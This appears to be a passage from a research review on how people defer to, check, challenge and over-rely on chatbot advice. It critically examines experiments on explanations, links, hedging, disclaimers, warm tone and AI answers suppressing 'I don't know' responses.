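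Averages can also hide differences between people with different general attitudes to AI. Lancaster University's *Why relying on AI may lead to poor decision making* describes research in which people with more positive attitudes to AI were worse at telling real faces from synthetic ones, but only when their guidance came from an AI rather than a human.

### Deference and being persuaded by reasons

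People may follow the same advice for different reasons. Deference means adopting a view because of who gave it. Suppose a chatbot tells a tenant that scuffed walls are ordinary wear. If she believes it because chatbots seem to know the law, she is deferring. If the chatbot points out that three years of normal living will mark any wall, and she can see for herself that this is true, its reasons have persuaded her. Learning later that the chatbot is unreliable should make her doubt the claim if she deferred, but she can keep believing it if the reasons persuaded her.

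Deferring to others is often sensible. Landes and colleagues give the example of a physicist who tells us that matter has more than four phases. Few of us could check this, so we take the physicist's word. Many philosophers are more wary of deference on moral questions. Someone who thinks eating meat is wrong only because a priest or professor said so may be right, but doesn't understand why.

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *The moral authority of ChatGPT*, showed that a chatbot can influence people's moral judgements even when they know the advice comes from a chatbot. ChatGPT gave inconsistent advice on the trolley problem, a thought experiment about whether to sacrifice one person to save several others, and people's judgements shifted towards whichever advice they saw. Yet 80% said the advice had not influenced them, according to Scimex's *Could ChatGPT influence our moral judgements?*.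 The researchers concluded that people underestimate the influence. The 80% figure alone wouldn't prove this, because the whole shift could have come from a minority who knew they had changed their minds.

Wolff also found that AI and human advice had comparable influence on responses to nine dilemmas about sacrificing people. The content of the advice mattered more than its source. Advice to stick to moral rules made people more likely to do so, while advice to bring about the best overall outcome had little effect.

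None of this shows whether people were deferring or responding to reasons. Landes and colleagues tried to find out in three studies of everyday dilemmas. In one dilemma, a man has promised to sell his uncle a laptop for $200 and then finds he could sell it online for $300. People answered on a slider from −50 (the selfish option) to 50 (the altruistic one).

In the first study, 189 people in the UK read four sentences of advice on each of six dilemmas. GPT-4o wrote all the advice, but half the participants thought it came from a philosopher called Frederick Shields. People who saw selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish than those who saw altruistic advice. The supposed source made no detectable difference, even though people rated the philosopher's advice as more reliable (57.6 out of 100, compared with 51.1 for the AI's).

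That comparison provides limited evidence. The ratings differed by only 6.5 points, so any difference in influence was likely to be small. The estimate was also imprecise. Within the margin of error, the source could have changed the effect of the advice by up to about 13 points, which is as large as the effect itself.

The second study is a much better test of whether a bad record matters, because it produced a large difference in how people saw the adviser. 490 people answered a dilemma, chatted with "AdviceAI" (GPT-4o under another name) about other problems, then got its advice on the original dilemma. For half of them, the researchers had told the model to be useless. It suggested "daily interpretive dance sessions" to one person who asked about lazy teammates. After two exchanges, people rated the useful version at 38 and the useless one at −33, on a scale from −50 to 50.

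Both groups received the same sensible-sounding final advice. The table shows how far answers moved, calculated from the study's published estimates. Positive numbers are shifts towards the altruistic option.

| Earlier advice | After altruistic advice | After selfish advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Useful | +6.2 | −17.6 |
| Useless | +11.5 | −17.6 |

The useless adviser was at least as influential as the useful one. Given the margin of error, a bad record could have reduced its influence by about a fifth, but probably not by more. The result is harder to interpret because the adviser's sensible final answer raised its rating from −33 to about 0. People may have decided that it gave bad advice about office politics but reasonable advice about laptops.

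Participants also rated AdviceAI as less trustworthy when it gave selfish advice, yet that advice moved them further. The larger shift doesn't show that distrust made the advice more persuasive, since people may have started near the altruistic end and had more room to move toward the selfish one.

The third study tested whether the reasons given for advice matter. AdviceAI gave 663 people only selfish advice, in one of three forms. The first included sensible reasons, such as what the extra $100 could pay for. The second included no reasons, but restated the dilemma after the recommendation to keep the length the same. The third included absurd reasons, such as that laptops become sentient and might feel underappreciated.

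When people saw only a recommendation, their answers moved about 7 points toward it. When it came with absurd reasons, their answers moved about 7 points away from it, though the researchers hadn't predicted this and urge caution about the result. People who saw sensible reasons were more likely to say the reasons had made them rethink, but their answers didn't move detectably further than those of people who saw no reasons.

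Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to each answer as long as it seems good enough. Nonsense puts them off, but the quality of the reasons doesn't sway them. In *Justification optional*, the trolley researchers report a similar result from 1,269 people, who accepted advice with a reason no more readily than advice without one, whether it came from a chatbot or a moral adviser.

There are two reasons to doubt that this is deference. First, sensible reasons may have had a small effect that the study missed. The published averages imply that answers moved by roughly 10 points with sensible reasons and 7 with none, though the difference could easily be chance. Second, and more seriously, everyone who read the dilemma knew that selling online would bring in another $100, so even a recommendation that gave no reasons may have prompted people to reconsider the money for themselves.

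### Why ratings and behaviour come apart

People may judge the message and pay little attention to the source, which would explain why AdviceAI's bad record hardly mattered. This also fits people's own accounts. When Kapadia and colleagues asked them to rank the three styles of advice, 66% said clear reasoning had influenced their ranking, and only 7% mentioned the displayed source. But the trolley experiment suggests that people don't always know what influences them. And if they were weighing the message carefully, sensible reasons should have helped more than they did.

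Landes and colleagues think people save effort by checking advice only for obvious nonsense and going along with it if they find none. *Justification optional* similarly suggests that advice may offer an easy way out of a dilemma. This could explain why absurd reasons backfired while good ones added little. But psychologists usually expect people who are saving effort to rely more on a source's reputation, because it is quicker to judge than an argument, and in the second study reputation hardly mattered. Neither set of experiments measured effort, so for now the effort explanation is a plausible guess.

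The gap could also come from asking people about AI in general, since someone may distrust AI but find a particular answer convincing. Kapadia and colleagues measured general trust in AI separately, and people with more of it trusted the advice more and felt more comfortable following it. But those links were considerably weaker once the researchers accounted for what people thought of the advice itself. The results of the investment game fit this explanation, since people's intentions about the advice predicted their behaviour better than their preference between humans and AIs did.

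This is probably the best explanation for many surveys, but it doesn't explain every result. Landes and colleagues asked people about one specific adviser they had just used, and its rating still didn't predict how influential it was. Part of the mismatch remains, though, because they asked about the adviser and not about its answer on the laptop. Their main analyses also compare groups, so they don't show whether the individuals who trusted AdviceAI most moved furthest.

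### An experiment that could separate the explanations

To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to vary the source, the reasons and the stakes separately in one experiment. Participants would answer a question, see advice, and answer again, and they would be paid for accuracy. Half of them, chosen at random, would get advice from an adviser that had done badly on earlier questions. The experiment would also vary whether people saw good reasons or none, and whether the payment was trivial or substantial.

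If people judge the advice itself, good reasons should make it more influential at any level of payment, and the adviser's record should matter little. If they are saving effort, reasons should matter little when the payment is trivial and more when it is large. If the adviser's record matters at every level of payment, that would be evidence that people defer to a source they trust.

To test whether trust questionnaires measure the wrong thing, researchers could ask participants how much they trust AI in general, the particular adviser, and the specific answer. If the questionnaires are the problem, trust in the answer should predict who follows the advice much better than trust in AI in general. Half of the participants should give their ratings only after deciding whether to follow the advice, because rating an answer might make people look at it more carefully.

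The reasons would have to contain facts that people couldn't supply themselves. For the tenant, that might be a local rule on how long paint should last, rather than a reminder that £300 is more than £200. Another group should answer twice without advice, to show how much answers drift on a second look. Some of the advice should also be wrong. Otherwise, the experiment could show that higher stakes make people respond to reasons, but not whether this makes them better at rejecting bad advice.

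## Checking an answer before using it

People who doubt a chatbot's answer can check it before deciding whether to follow it. Checking means looking for evidence or confirmation of an answer, before or after using it. The tenant might read the government's page on deposits, ring a housing charity, ask a second chatbot, or ask the first one which law its answer is based on.

Challenging an answer means disputing it or offering a different one. Asking "Which law says so?" is a check, while saying "the deadline is 14 days, not 30" is a challenge. Someone who carries on without doing either appears to have accepted the answer.

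A check can also fail to show the tenant whether the answer is right. She may ask the model "are you sure?" and get the same mistake again, or find a website with the same error.

### When a check is worth the effort

Checking takes time and attention. Regular chatbot users quoted in *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026) described comparing answers from several chatbots or confirming an answer elsewhere. A chatbot saves them time only if prompting it, checking its output and fixing the mistakes take less time than the work it replaces.

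A simple calculation shows when it is reasonable to skip a check:

value of a check = (chance the answer is wrong × chance the check reveals it × loss from acting on it) − cost of the check

Suppose a chatbot tells the tenant that she has three months to dispute a £300 deduction. There is a 10% chance that this is wrong, in which case she would miss the deadline and lose a claim she would have won. If the answer is wrong, a call to a housing charity would reveal the mistake nine times out of ten. Ignoring the time it takes, the call is worth 0.1 × 0.9 × £300 = £27, so she should make it if half an hour on hold bothers her less than losing £27. If the chance of error were only 1%, the call would be worth £2.70. Most people would sensibly skip it, though a few of them would lose £300 as a result.

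The calculation is difficult because people rarely know how likely an answer is to be wrong. It also leaves out the possibility that checking will mislead them. In five experiments by Aslett and colleagues, summarised in *The Decision to Verify*, searching online made people 18–22% more likely to rate false or misleading articles as true.

*PA-User* (2026) builds a similar rule into a simulated user, who accepts, verifies or discards each item depending on trust, stakes and how much effort it has left. On a scale from 0 to 1, the stakes are 0.95 for medicine, 0.85 for finance and 0.20 for simple explanations of everyday topics. When all stakes are set to zero, the simulated user accepts everything. The simulation shows what the rule leads to, but not whether people follow it.

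*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* reports five experiments in which 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. In easy mazes, people accepted wrong answers equally often with and without explanations. In harder mazes, they accepted fewer wrong answers when the AI explained them, presumably because following an explanation took much less work than solving the maze. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when they were paid more for right ones. They seem to have weighed the effort of checking against the reward. However, a path through a maze is easier to check than a chatbot's advice about tenancy law.

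A participant in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) reported checking more when a mistake would matter more, when they knew too little to judge the answer, and when the answer seemed illogical. Checking answers that seem illogical doesn't catch mistakes that look sensible, which language models often make.

In a survey reported in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), 94.7% of people said they verify chatbots' answers some of the time but not always, and 38.9% said high stakes prompt them to double-check. "Some of the time" may not be often. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026) reports a user study of several chatbots in which ChatGPT's users engaged most with its references, but the rates were only about 22% for hovering over them and 12% for clicking. Satisfaction was still high, which may have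 been reasonable if little depended on the answers.

### Checking and challenging in recorded conversations

*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) is the largest study of what people do after reading an answer. It uses conversation logs to examine 489,283 pairs of a model's answer and the user's next message, taken from 98,007 English-language conversations in two collections. ShareChat contains conversations that people shared publicly, and the study used those with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity. WildChat contains ChatGPT conversations from people who agreed to have them recorded.

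A language model labelled every pair. In about a quarter, the answer contained no claim or recommendation that anyone could check, or the user's reply didn't clearly engage with it. The other 368,644 pairs qualified for one of three labels:

- Accepting means going on without any visible doubt. The user doesn't have to say that they agree.
- Checking means asking for evidence, grounds or confirmation without offering a competing answer.
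- Challenging means saying that the answer is wrong, or proposing a correction or alternative. A message that both asks for a source and offers a correction counts as a challenge.

Biswas and Lin use "scrutiny" to mean either checking or challenging. Scrutiny made up 28.7% of the qualifying pairs overall, 30.3% of those in ShareChat and 25.2% of those in WildChat.

In 31.9% of qualifying pairs, the answer invoked an outside authority, such as research, experts or an official report. Only 1.33% contained an explicit web address that users could check. Answers that mentioned an authority were hardly more likely than others to include an address.

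The true gap is probably smaller. A reviewer looked at about 20 of the answers flagged for invoking authority and agreed with only 67% of the flags, which would lower the 31.9% to roughly 21%. ChatGPT and Gemini can also show sources outside the text of an answer, and the ShareChat files don't preserve these in a comparable form, so users may have had more links to click than the 1.33% reflects.

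The next table shows which features of an answer were associated with checking and challenging. A value of 1.83 means that the ratio of checking replies to accepting ones was 1.83 times as high when the answer had that feature, controlling for opening topic, answer length, model and several other factors.

| Feature of the answer | Checking | Challenging |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Declines part or all of the request | 1.83 | 2.09 |
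| Contains a web address* | 1.73 | 1.86 |
| Has a disclaimer | 1.47 | 1.67 |
| Presents a claim as documented | 1.27 | 1.22 |
| Suggests verifying the answer | 1.23 | 1.24 |
| Invokes an outside authority | 1.18 | 1.07 |
| Expresses uncertainty | 1.10 | 1.04 |
| Expresses confidence | 0.96 | 1.08 |

*Holding constant the platform, but not the exact model.

Most of these features were associated with both checking and challenging. Only uncertainty was clearly more associated with checking than with challenging, and the difference was small. The difference was larger in requests for technical help, where people checked uncertain answers slightly more often than other answers and challenged them less often. When people were seeking information, refusals were more strongly associated with challenges (2.93) than with checks (1.83).

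These are correlations, so the features may not have made people check. Answers containing web addresses, for example, may get more scrutiny because sceptical users ask for sources and then keep asking questions. The features of an answer were also poor predictors of the user's reply. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.551, while the topic, the type of request and the point in the conversation scored 0.592.

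Scrutiny was concentrated in certain conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five qualifying replies, over 70% of replies showed scrutiny. These sceptical conversations made up 14.0% of those that began with a request for technical help and 5.2% of those that began with writing. Users checked 21.9% of answers that came right after one they had checked, compared with 8.2% after one they had accepted. About four-fifths of that gap remained when the researchers shuffled the order of replies within each conversation, so the gap mostly reflects differences between conversations.

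Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) examined 9,830 conversations with Claude. Users were less likely to check facts (by 3.7 percentage points) and to question Claude's reasoning (by 3.1 points) when it produced something like a document or an app. People may scrutinise polished work less, but they could also have tested the app or shown the document to a colleague, which a conversation log would not record.

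One person reviewed a sample of Biswas and Lin's labels and agreed with 89% of the checking labels and 92% of the challenging ones. Nobody else independently reviewed the same cases, so it is unclear whether other people would distinguish checking from challenging in the same way. The review also gives no estimate of how many checks and challenges the model missed. The reviewer rejected 19% of the sampled "accepting" labels. If people were checking or challenging the answer in all of those cases, the true rate of scrutiny would be close to 40%, but in some they may not have engaged with the answer at all.

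A more serious limit is that the logs don't record clicks, searches or phone calls. If the tenant reads an answer, calls a charity to confirm it and comes back to ask for a draft letter, she is counted as accepting the answer, and if she never comes back, she isn't in the data. The other 71.3% of replies therefore can't be taken as the share of answers that people accepted without checking. Most of the checks that do appear are weak, because the user is asking the model to confirm its own answer.

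### Who checks, and whether a warm manner matters

To see what people look up elsewhere, researchers have to track what they do outside the chat. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne did this with a browser extension that recorded which pages 199 people opened while answering six multiple-choice questions. Each question came with an answer from a chatbot based on GPT-4.1, and three of the six answers were wrong. People could question the chatbot, press a button for a web search or use any other source.

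Many people either always checked or never did. Counting only ordinary web pages, not chatbots or AI summaries, 82 people looked something up for all six questions and 63 did so for none. Whether people checked hardly depended on the question.

Yazan and colleagues found that people who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to open other sources and more likely to ask the chatbot further questions. They conclude that prior trust shapes checking, but they measured trust after the task, so checking could also have affected trust. Someone who looked up six answers and found three mistakes might well report less trust than someone who looked up none.

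People showed no detectable difference in how often they checked the chatbot's right and wrong answers. This matters for the calculation above because checking is more useful when an answer is more likely to be wrong, and people apparently couldn't tell when that was. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports the same result for people who saw plain answers, but some ways of displaying uncertainty led people to search more when the answer was wrong.

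The experiment also varied the chatbot's manner. Half the participants got a warm version that opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis but gave the same facts as the neutral version. Warmth had no detectable effect on checking, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a large effect. When the chatbot was wrong, participants' odds of agreeing with it were about twice as high with the warm version.

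Yazan and colleagues suggest that warmth nudges people towards the chatbot when their sources conflict, but it may simply make people more inclined to agree. When the chatbot was right, the odds of agreeing with it were also nearly twice as high with the warm version, though this result narrowly missed statistical significance. So there is little reason to think that warmth matters more when the chatbot is wrong. Warmth also didn't detectably lower accuracy on the questions the chatbot got wrong, perhaps because people who rejected its answer could still choose one of two other wrong options.

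People who opened more ordinary web pages didn't give better answers. The study's design made this likely, because the researchers had chosen wrong answers that were common in search results. One question was when a country first recognised internet access as a basic human right. The correct answer was 2009, but the chatbot answered 2000, the year Estonia gave internet access a legal basis, so someone who searched could easily find support for the mistake.

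The researchers propose checking one AI's answer with a second AI, but the evidence that this helps is thin. People who consulted more AI sources answered more accurately. However, the same person was no more accurate on questions for which they consulted more AI sources than usual, so people who use several AI tools may just be better at such questions.

The sample may be unusual too. Most people who began the survey left when they learned they had to install the extension, and those who stayed knew it was recording them. Only £0.10 was at stake on each question, so never checking may have been sensible.

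### A verification button for false health advice

In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar tested whether a checking tool would make people more sceptical of a chatbot. They told 477 people that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each person sent it one question from a prepared list and got false information back, in either a highly conversational style or a plainer one. One false claim was that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy.

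The researchers also varied whether people got a warning or a way to check the answer. Some people got neither, and some saw a small icon warning that the information might be wrong. Others had a button that showed whether evidence backed the answer. Some of them had to press it before going on, and the rest could choose whether to press it.

People found the false information more credible when the chatbot was more conversational. Liao and Sundar explain this with a "negative machine heuristic", the assumption that machines are mechanical and can't make subjective judgements or detect emotions. A conversational style made people less likely to assume this about the chatbot.

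In a study described in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, a Penn State news article (McVerry, 2026), nearly half of the people who could choose whether to use a verification button pressed it. Trust fell only among those who did, and the warning icon alone was not enough to lower it. People who verified were also less likely to accept the false claims.

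Half is much higher than the 12% who clicked on ChatGPT's references in the user study. A button next to a single health answer takes almost no effort to press, and people who think they are testing a product may be more likely to try its features. When pressing is voluntary, comparing people who pressed with people who didn't can also be misleading, because those who pressed may have been more suspicious from the start. The compulsory button avoids this problem if researchers compare everyone who had to press it with everyone who had no tool, because participants were assigned to those groups at random.

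All the health information in the study was false, so any drop in trust counted as an improvement. A tool that made people suspicious of everything would have done just as well. The study would need to include some true answers to test whether the button helps people tell good advice from bad.

### Inferring over-reliance from clicks and keystrokes

Some researchers hope to detect over-reliance while people are still working, from how they read, copy and edit. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded 77 people using a chatbot based on GPT-4 to rank items by their usefulness for surviving on the moon or in a desert, summarise a scientific article and plan a trip to Copenhagen.

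The researchers had planted mistakes in the chatbot's answers and told it to defend them if anyone objected. In the summary and trip tasks, they measured over-reliance as the share of planted mistakes that ended up in the person's work. In the ranking task, they measured it as how much worse the person did with the chatbot than without it.

A browser extension logged scrolling, typing, copying, pasting and pauses. Liu and colleagues cut these logs into stretches of 10 to 60 seconds and used a program to group similar stretches together. Then they looked for groups that came mainly from people with high or low scores. They describe five patterns:

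| Behaviour | Task | People who over-relied more | People who over-relied less |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copying | Trip | Pasted 5–6 times a minute, often whole paragraphs | Pasted 1–3 times a minute and sometimes edited the text |
| Reading | Summary, trip | No clear pattern | Read the task closely at the start |
| Switching | Ranking | Went back to the chatbot for each item | Read its answer, then ranked the items alone |
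| Editing | Summary | Scrolled quickly and moved large blocks of text | Changed particular words and phrases |
| Hesitating | Ranking | Paused, then typed and deleted questions to the chatbot | No clear pattern |

Scores based on results can't separate "active rational reliance" from "passive blind compliance", a weakness Liu and colleagues want to overcome. A person might adopt an answer because its reasons hold up, or paste it in without reading it. The five patterns seem useful for distinguishing these cases, since someone who rewrites a pasted paragraph has presumably read it.

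The researchers wanted a better measure than people's scores, but they used those scores to identify the patterns. They labeled each stretch of activity with the person's score for the whole task, so a pattern shows what people who kept more of the planted mistakes tended to do, but not what they were thinking. Someone who considered a false but convincing explanation and accepted it gets the same score as someone who never read it.

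The hesitation pattern appeared only among people who over-relied heavily, yet some of them questioned the chatbot, with messages such as "But there is no air on the moon?" One participant explained their disagreement to the chatbot and reported that "it convinced me". Checking the answer this way didn't help them because the chatbot had instructions to stand by its mistakes.

Fast copying is also hard to interpret, because the person might not be paying attention, might already know the text is right, or might plan to check it later. Everyone had 15 minutes per task, which may have forced careful people to hurry. Participants described their strategies afterwards, but often vaguely, and the researchers had no direct measure of what anyone was thinking during the task. Some patterns also rest on very few people, such as the nine in the hesitation group. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that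 they have too little data to build a model that predicts over-reliance.

A better test would randomly give people right or wrong answers and compare which ones they accept. If heavy copying signals passive acceptance, people who copy heavily should adopt wrong answers about as often as right ones. If they adopt right answers much more often, they must be judging the content somehow, even if they seem to read little of it. Researchers could compare people who copy heavily with those who don't using RAIR and RSR, which measure how well people take right advice and resist wrong advice. This would show what copying usually indicates across many people, but researchers still couldn't tell from a single paste whether the person had judged the answer.

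## How the content of an answer changes reliance

Suppose a chatbot tells the tenant that her landlord is allowed to charge for the stained carpet. It gives a reason, links to a government page and says it is fairly sure. The reason, the link and the stated confidence may each make her more likely to accept the answer, but not all of them help her judge whether it is right.

### Grounds and cues

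A ground is a feature of an answer that indicates whether the answer is right. A mere cue is a feature that makes people more likely to accept an answer whether it is right or wrong. Suppose a chatbot tells a tenant the rule on stains and cites a government page. If the page sets out the rule, the citation is a ground, because the tenant could read the page and see if the chatbot had the rule wrong. The chatbot's confident tone is a mere cue if it sounds confident about everything.

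The same feature of an answer can be a ground for relying on it in one case and a mere cue in another. A link is only a cue for a tenant who is reassured by it but never opens it. A confident tone would become a ground if a model used it only for answers that were very likely to be right.

To tell which one they are dealing with, researchers need to see how people respond to right answers and to wrong ones:

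gain in discrimination = rise in acceptance of right answers − rise in acceptance of wrong answers

A feature helps people tell good advice from bad only if this number is above zero. A mere cue can still improve decisions if most of the advice is right.

### Explanations, links and contradictions

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested how explanations and links affect reliance among 308 American adults. Each person answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each question came with a reply from a fictional AI called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Some replies gave only an answer, while others added an explanation, three links or both.

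The researchers had produced the explanations by asking ChatGPT why a given answer was correct, once for the right answer and once for the wrong one, and it gave an explanation both times. Participants therefore couldn't judge whether Theta was right from the mere presence of an explanation or links. Any evidence had to come from what the explanations and linked pages said.

| What the reply contained | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Difference (points) |
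| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| Answer and links | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 |
| Answer, explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 |

People agreed more with bare answers when the answers were wrong than when they were right, because the researchers had picked questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong. The important result is how each feature changed agreement.

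Links raised agreement with right answers by 6.2 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10.0, widening the gap between them by 16.2 points. Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers, by 11.0 and 4.6 points. The researchers don't report the resulting 6.4-point increase in the gap among their statistically significant effects, so explanations may have worked mostly as a cue to agree. People also asked fewer follow-up questions when they saw an explanation. When Theta gave a wrong answer with no explanation or links, 65% of people wrote a follow-up question, compared with 28% when it gave an explanation.

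*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of this research, suggests that links make an answer easier to check, while an explanation may make it feel complete without making it easier to judge. These results fit that suggestion, but people opened a link in only about a quarter of the cases where they had one, and 189 of the 308 never opened any. Those who opened a link after a wrong answer got the question right more often than those who didn't (37% compared with 24%), but they still went along with the wrong answer in nearly two thirds of cases.

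The links also served partly as a cue that the answer was reliable. People who got a wrong answer with links were more confident in their final answer (5.4 out of 7) than those who got a wrong answer alone (4.9). These links led to real, relevant pages that were mostly accurate. Weaker sources might reassure people just as much but do less to correct them, as with the doctors who gave up right answers when they thought a citation supported the AI's wrong one.

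Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One of Theta's responses, for example, had more than two thirds of South Americans living in Brazil but gave Brazil's population as 213 million out of 430 million. None of the explanations for right answers contradicted themselves, so a contradiction was a very good reason to reject an answer. People still agreed with 69.7% of the self-contradicting answers, compared with 83.3% of the other wrong answers that came with explanations. The researchers didn't insert the contradictions, which appeared in only three questions, so other differences between the questions may explain the gap.

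In an earlier, smaller study by Kim and colleagues, many of the 16 participants thought ChatGPT's explanations showed how it had reached its answers. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) points out that an explanation can be persuasive without matching the process that produced the answer. This may not matter much to the tenant if the chatbot cites a real rule about stains, because she can use that rule as a reason even if the model would have given the same answer without it. But it would matter if she took a neat chain of reasoning as proof that the model had worked carefully.

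Whether to include explanations depends on how often the model is right. Theta was right 50% of the time, and people got 52.6% of questions right with links alone and 51.5% with links and an explanation. If they responded the same way to a model that was right 90% of the time, the figures would be 69.2% and 74.2%. People would be no better at spotting the model's mistakes, but the benefit of accepting more right answers would outweigh the harm of accepting more wrong ones.

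### Saying "I'm not sure"

The wording of an answer can greatly change how much people rely on it when they have nothing else to judge it by. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) compared dozens of ways to introduce an answer to a trivia question. People could either use the answer or look one up themselves. They relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 68% of those that began with the fairly neutral "I would answer it's", and 96% of those that began "I am certain it's".

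These figures show how strongly people respond to the wording of an answer, but the wording is a good reason to trust or doubt the answer only if the model expresses doubt mainly when it is likely to be wrong. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, one of the first large experiments on whether such wording helps, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people look for medical information with a search engine built on a language model. When the system's answers included phrases like "I'm not sure, but…", people agreed with it less and got more questions right. An exploratory analysis attributed the improvement to people accepting fewer wrong answers, though they still accepted some.

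Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but…", had similar but weaker effects that were not statistically significant. Kim and colleagues conclude that the precise language matters. They may be right, but a significant result for one wording and a non-significant result for another don't show that the first works better.

Hedges are more useful when they fall on the answers most likely to be wrong. Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions about rental deposits and gets 20 wrong. It hedges on 25 answers, of which 15 are wrong, and sounds sure of the other 75, of which five are wrong. A tenant who checks only the hedged answers can catch 15 of the 20 mistakes. If the chatbot hedged on 25 answers at random, checking those would catch about five. If it hedged on all 100, the hedges wouldn't help her choose which answers to check.

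### Disclaimers, highlighting and unstated answers

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, explanations helped when they made checking the answer easier than solving the problem. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested three other ways to make people think about an answer. Each of their 400 participants answered two difficult logic questions from the LSAT, the law school admission test, and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. Participants first answered alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again, and they earned a small bonus for accuracy. The researchers chose at random whether each piece of advice was good or bad.

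A quarter of the participants saw plain advice with a short explanation. The others saw one of three altered versions:

- A disclaimer at the end reminded people to verify the information and adapt it to their problem. It was the same on every answer.
- Red and pink highlighting marked words the model had been unsure of. A language model builds text piece by piece, giving each possible next piece a probability. The researchers marked pieces in red if their log probability was below −1, which is a probability of about 37%, and in pink if it was below −0.5, or about 61%.
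- An unstated answer left people to work out the recommendation from the argument or, for the jars, to do the last step of the calculation.

The table gives the results for the logic questions, counting only cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer.

| Version | Accepted right advice | Accepted wrong advice | Difference (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain advice | 66% | 56% | 10 |
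| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 27 |
| Highlighting | 52% | 38% | 14 |
| Unstated answer | 58% | 37% | 21 |

All three versions reduced acceptance of wrong advice, though the disclaimer's effect was only borderline significant. With highlighting, and with unstated answers, people also appeared to accept less of the right advice. Those drops could be due to chance, but the overall pattern looks more like general caution than a better ability to tell right advice from wrong.

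The disclaimer did best, which is surprising because a sentence attached to every answer can't show which ones are wrong. If it helped, it must have done so by making people look harder at the rest of the advice, but the evidence that it helped is thin. Bo and colleagues scored each version by dividing the share of good advice people accepted by the share of bad advice they accepted. They compared this ratio with the ratio for plain advice 12 times, across both tasks and several ways of counting acceptance. The only significant improvement came from the disclaimer on the logic questions (p = 0.04), and one such result in 12 could easily be luck. No version detectably improved final accuracy.

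Another drawback of the ratio is that it can rise when people follow less advice of both kinds. If they go from accepting 60% of good advice and 50% of bad advice to accepting 30% and 20%, the ratio rises from 1.2 to 1.5, though the gap between the two rates is still ten percentage points.

In the jar task, no version clearly improved the ratio. Leaving the answer unstated made people less likely to follow bad advice, but also less likely to follow good advice. If any movement towards the advice counts as acceptance, people accepted 91% of the helpful plain advice and 85% of the harmful plain advice. When they had to finish the calculation themselves, the figures fell to 67% and 57%, presumably partly because some people decided it wasn't worth the effort.

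Highlighting could be based on the model's own probabilities, but a low probability for a word doesn't mean that the claim is doubtful. A model could split the probability between "stain" and "mark" and still be right about who pays for the damage, or it could assign a high probability to a false deadline. People who saw highlighting also rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful.

Other evidence on warnings is discouraging. In one experiment that Blanchard and colleagues review, medical students followed ChatGPT's diagnostic advice just as readily with or without a notice that it can make mistakes. Blanchard and colleagues found more promise in telling people where a system tends to fail, although few studies have tried it. For the tenant, "I often get local deadlines wrong" would be much more useful than "I can make mistakes".

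### When any answer will do

A chatbot's most powerful cue may be that it gives an answer at all. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Each person answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Everyone could say that they didn't know, and some could also get an answer from a language model, Step 3.5 Flash. The model was almost always wrong, because the researchers had chosen the questions to make it fail.

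In the second of the five experiments, people without the model declined to answer 44% of the time, compared with 3% for people who could consult it. In the third, when no money was at stake, people who could consult the model rated their confidence at 75.9 out of 100, compared with 29.6 for those who couldn't. Across the three experiments that scored accuracy, people who could consult the model were right 9.2% of the time, compared with 27.5% for those who couldn't.

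The fourth experiment, with 843 people, tested how money affected participants' answers. Half of them earned ten cents for each right answer, lost ten cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. The table's figures for wrong answers are the total minus the other two columns.

| Condition | Right | Declined | Wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI, no money at stake | 28% | 32% | 40% |
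| AI available, no money at stake | 11% | 2% | 87% |
| No AI, money at stake | 27% | 41% | 32% |
| AI available, money at stake | 16% | 8% | 76% |

Under these payments, answering makes sense only if a person is more than 50% likely to be right. People without the model judged this fairly well, losing about half a cent per question on average. People with the model lost about six cents. The payments made them ask it for advice less often (4.5 times out of six instead of 5.3), and they got more questions right. But they still declined to answer far less often than people without the model.

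The model also affected people who could have answered correctly without it. People were assigned to groups at random, so about the same share of each group should have known the answers. Many people with the model must therefore have given up a right answer or never looked for one. The results were much the same in the last experiment, where the model's answer appeared automatically.

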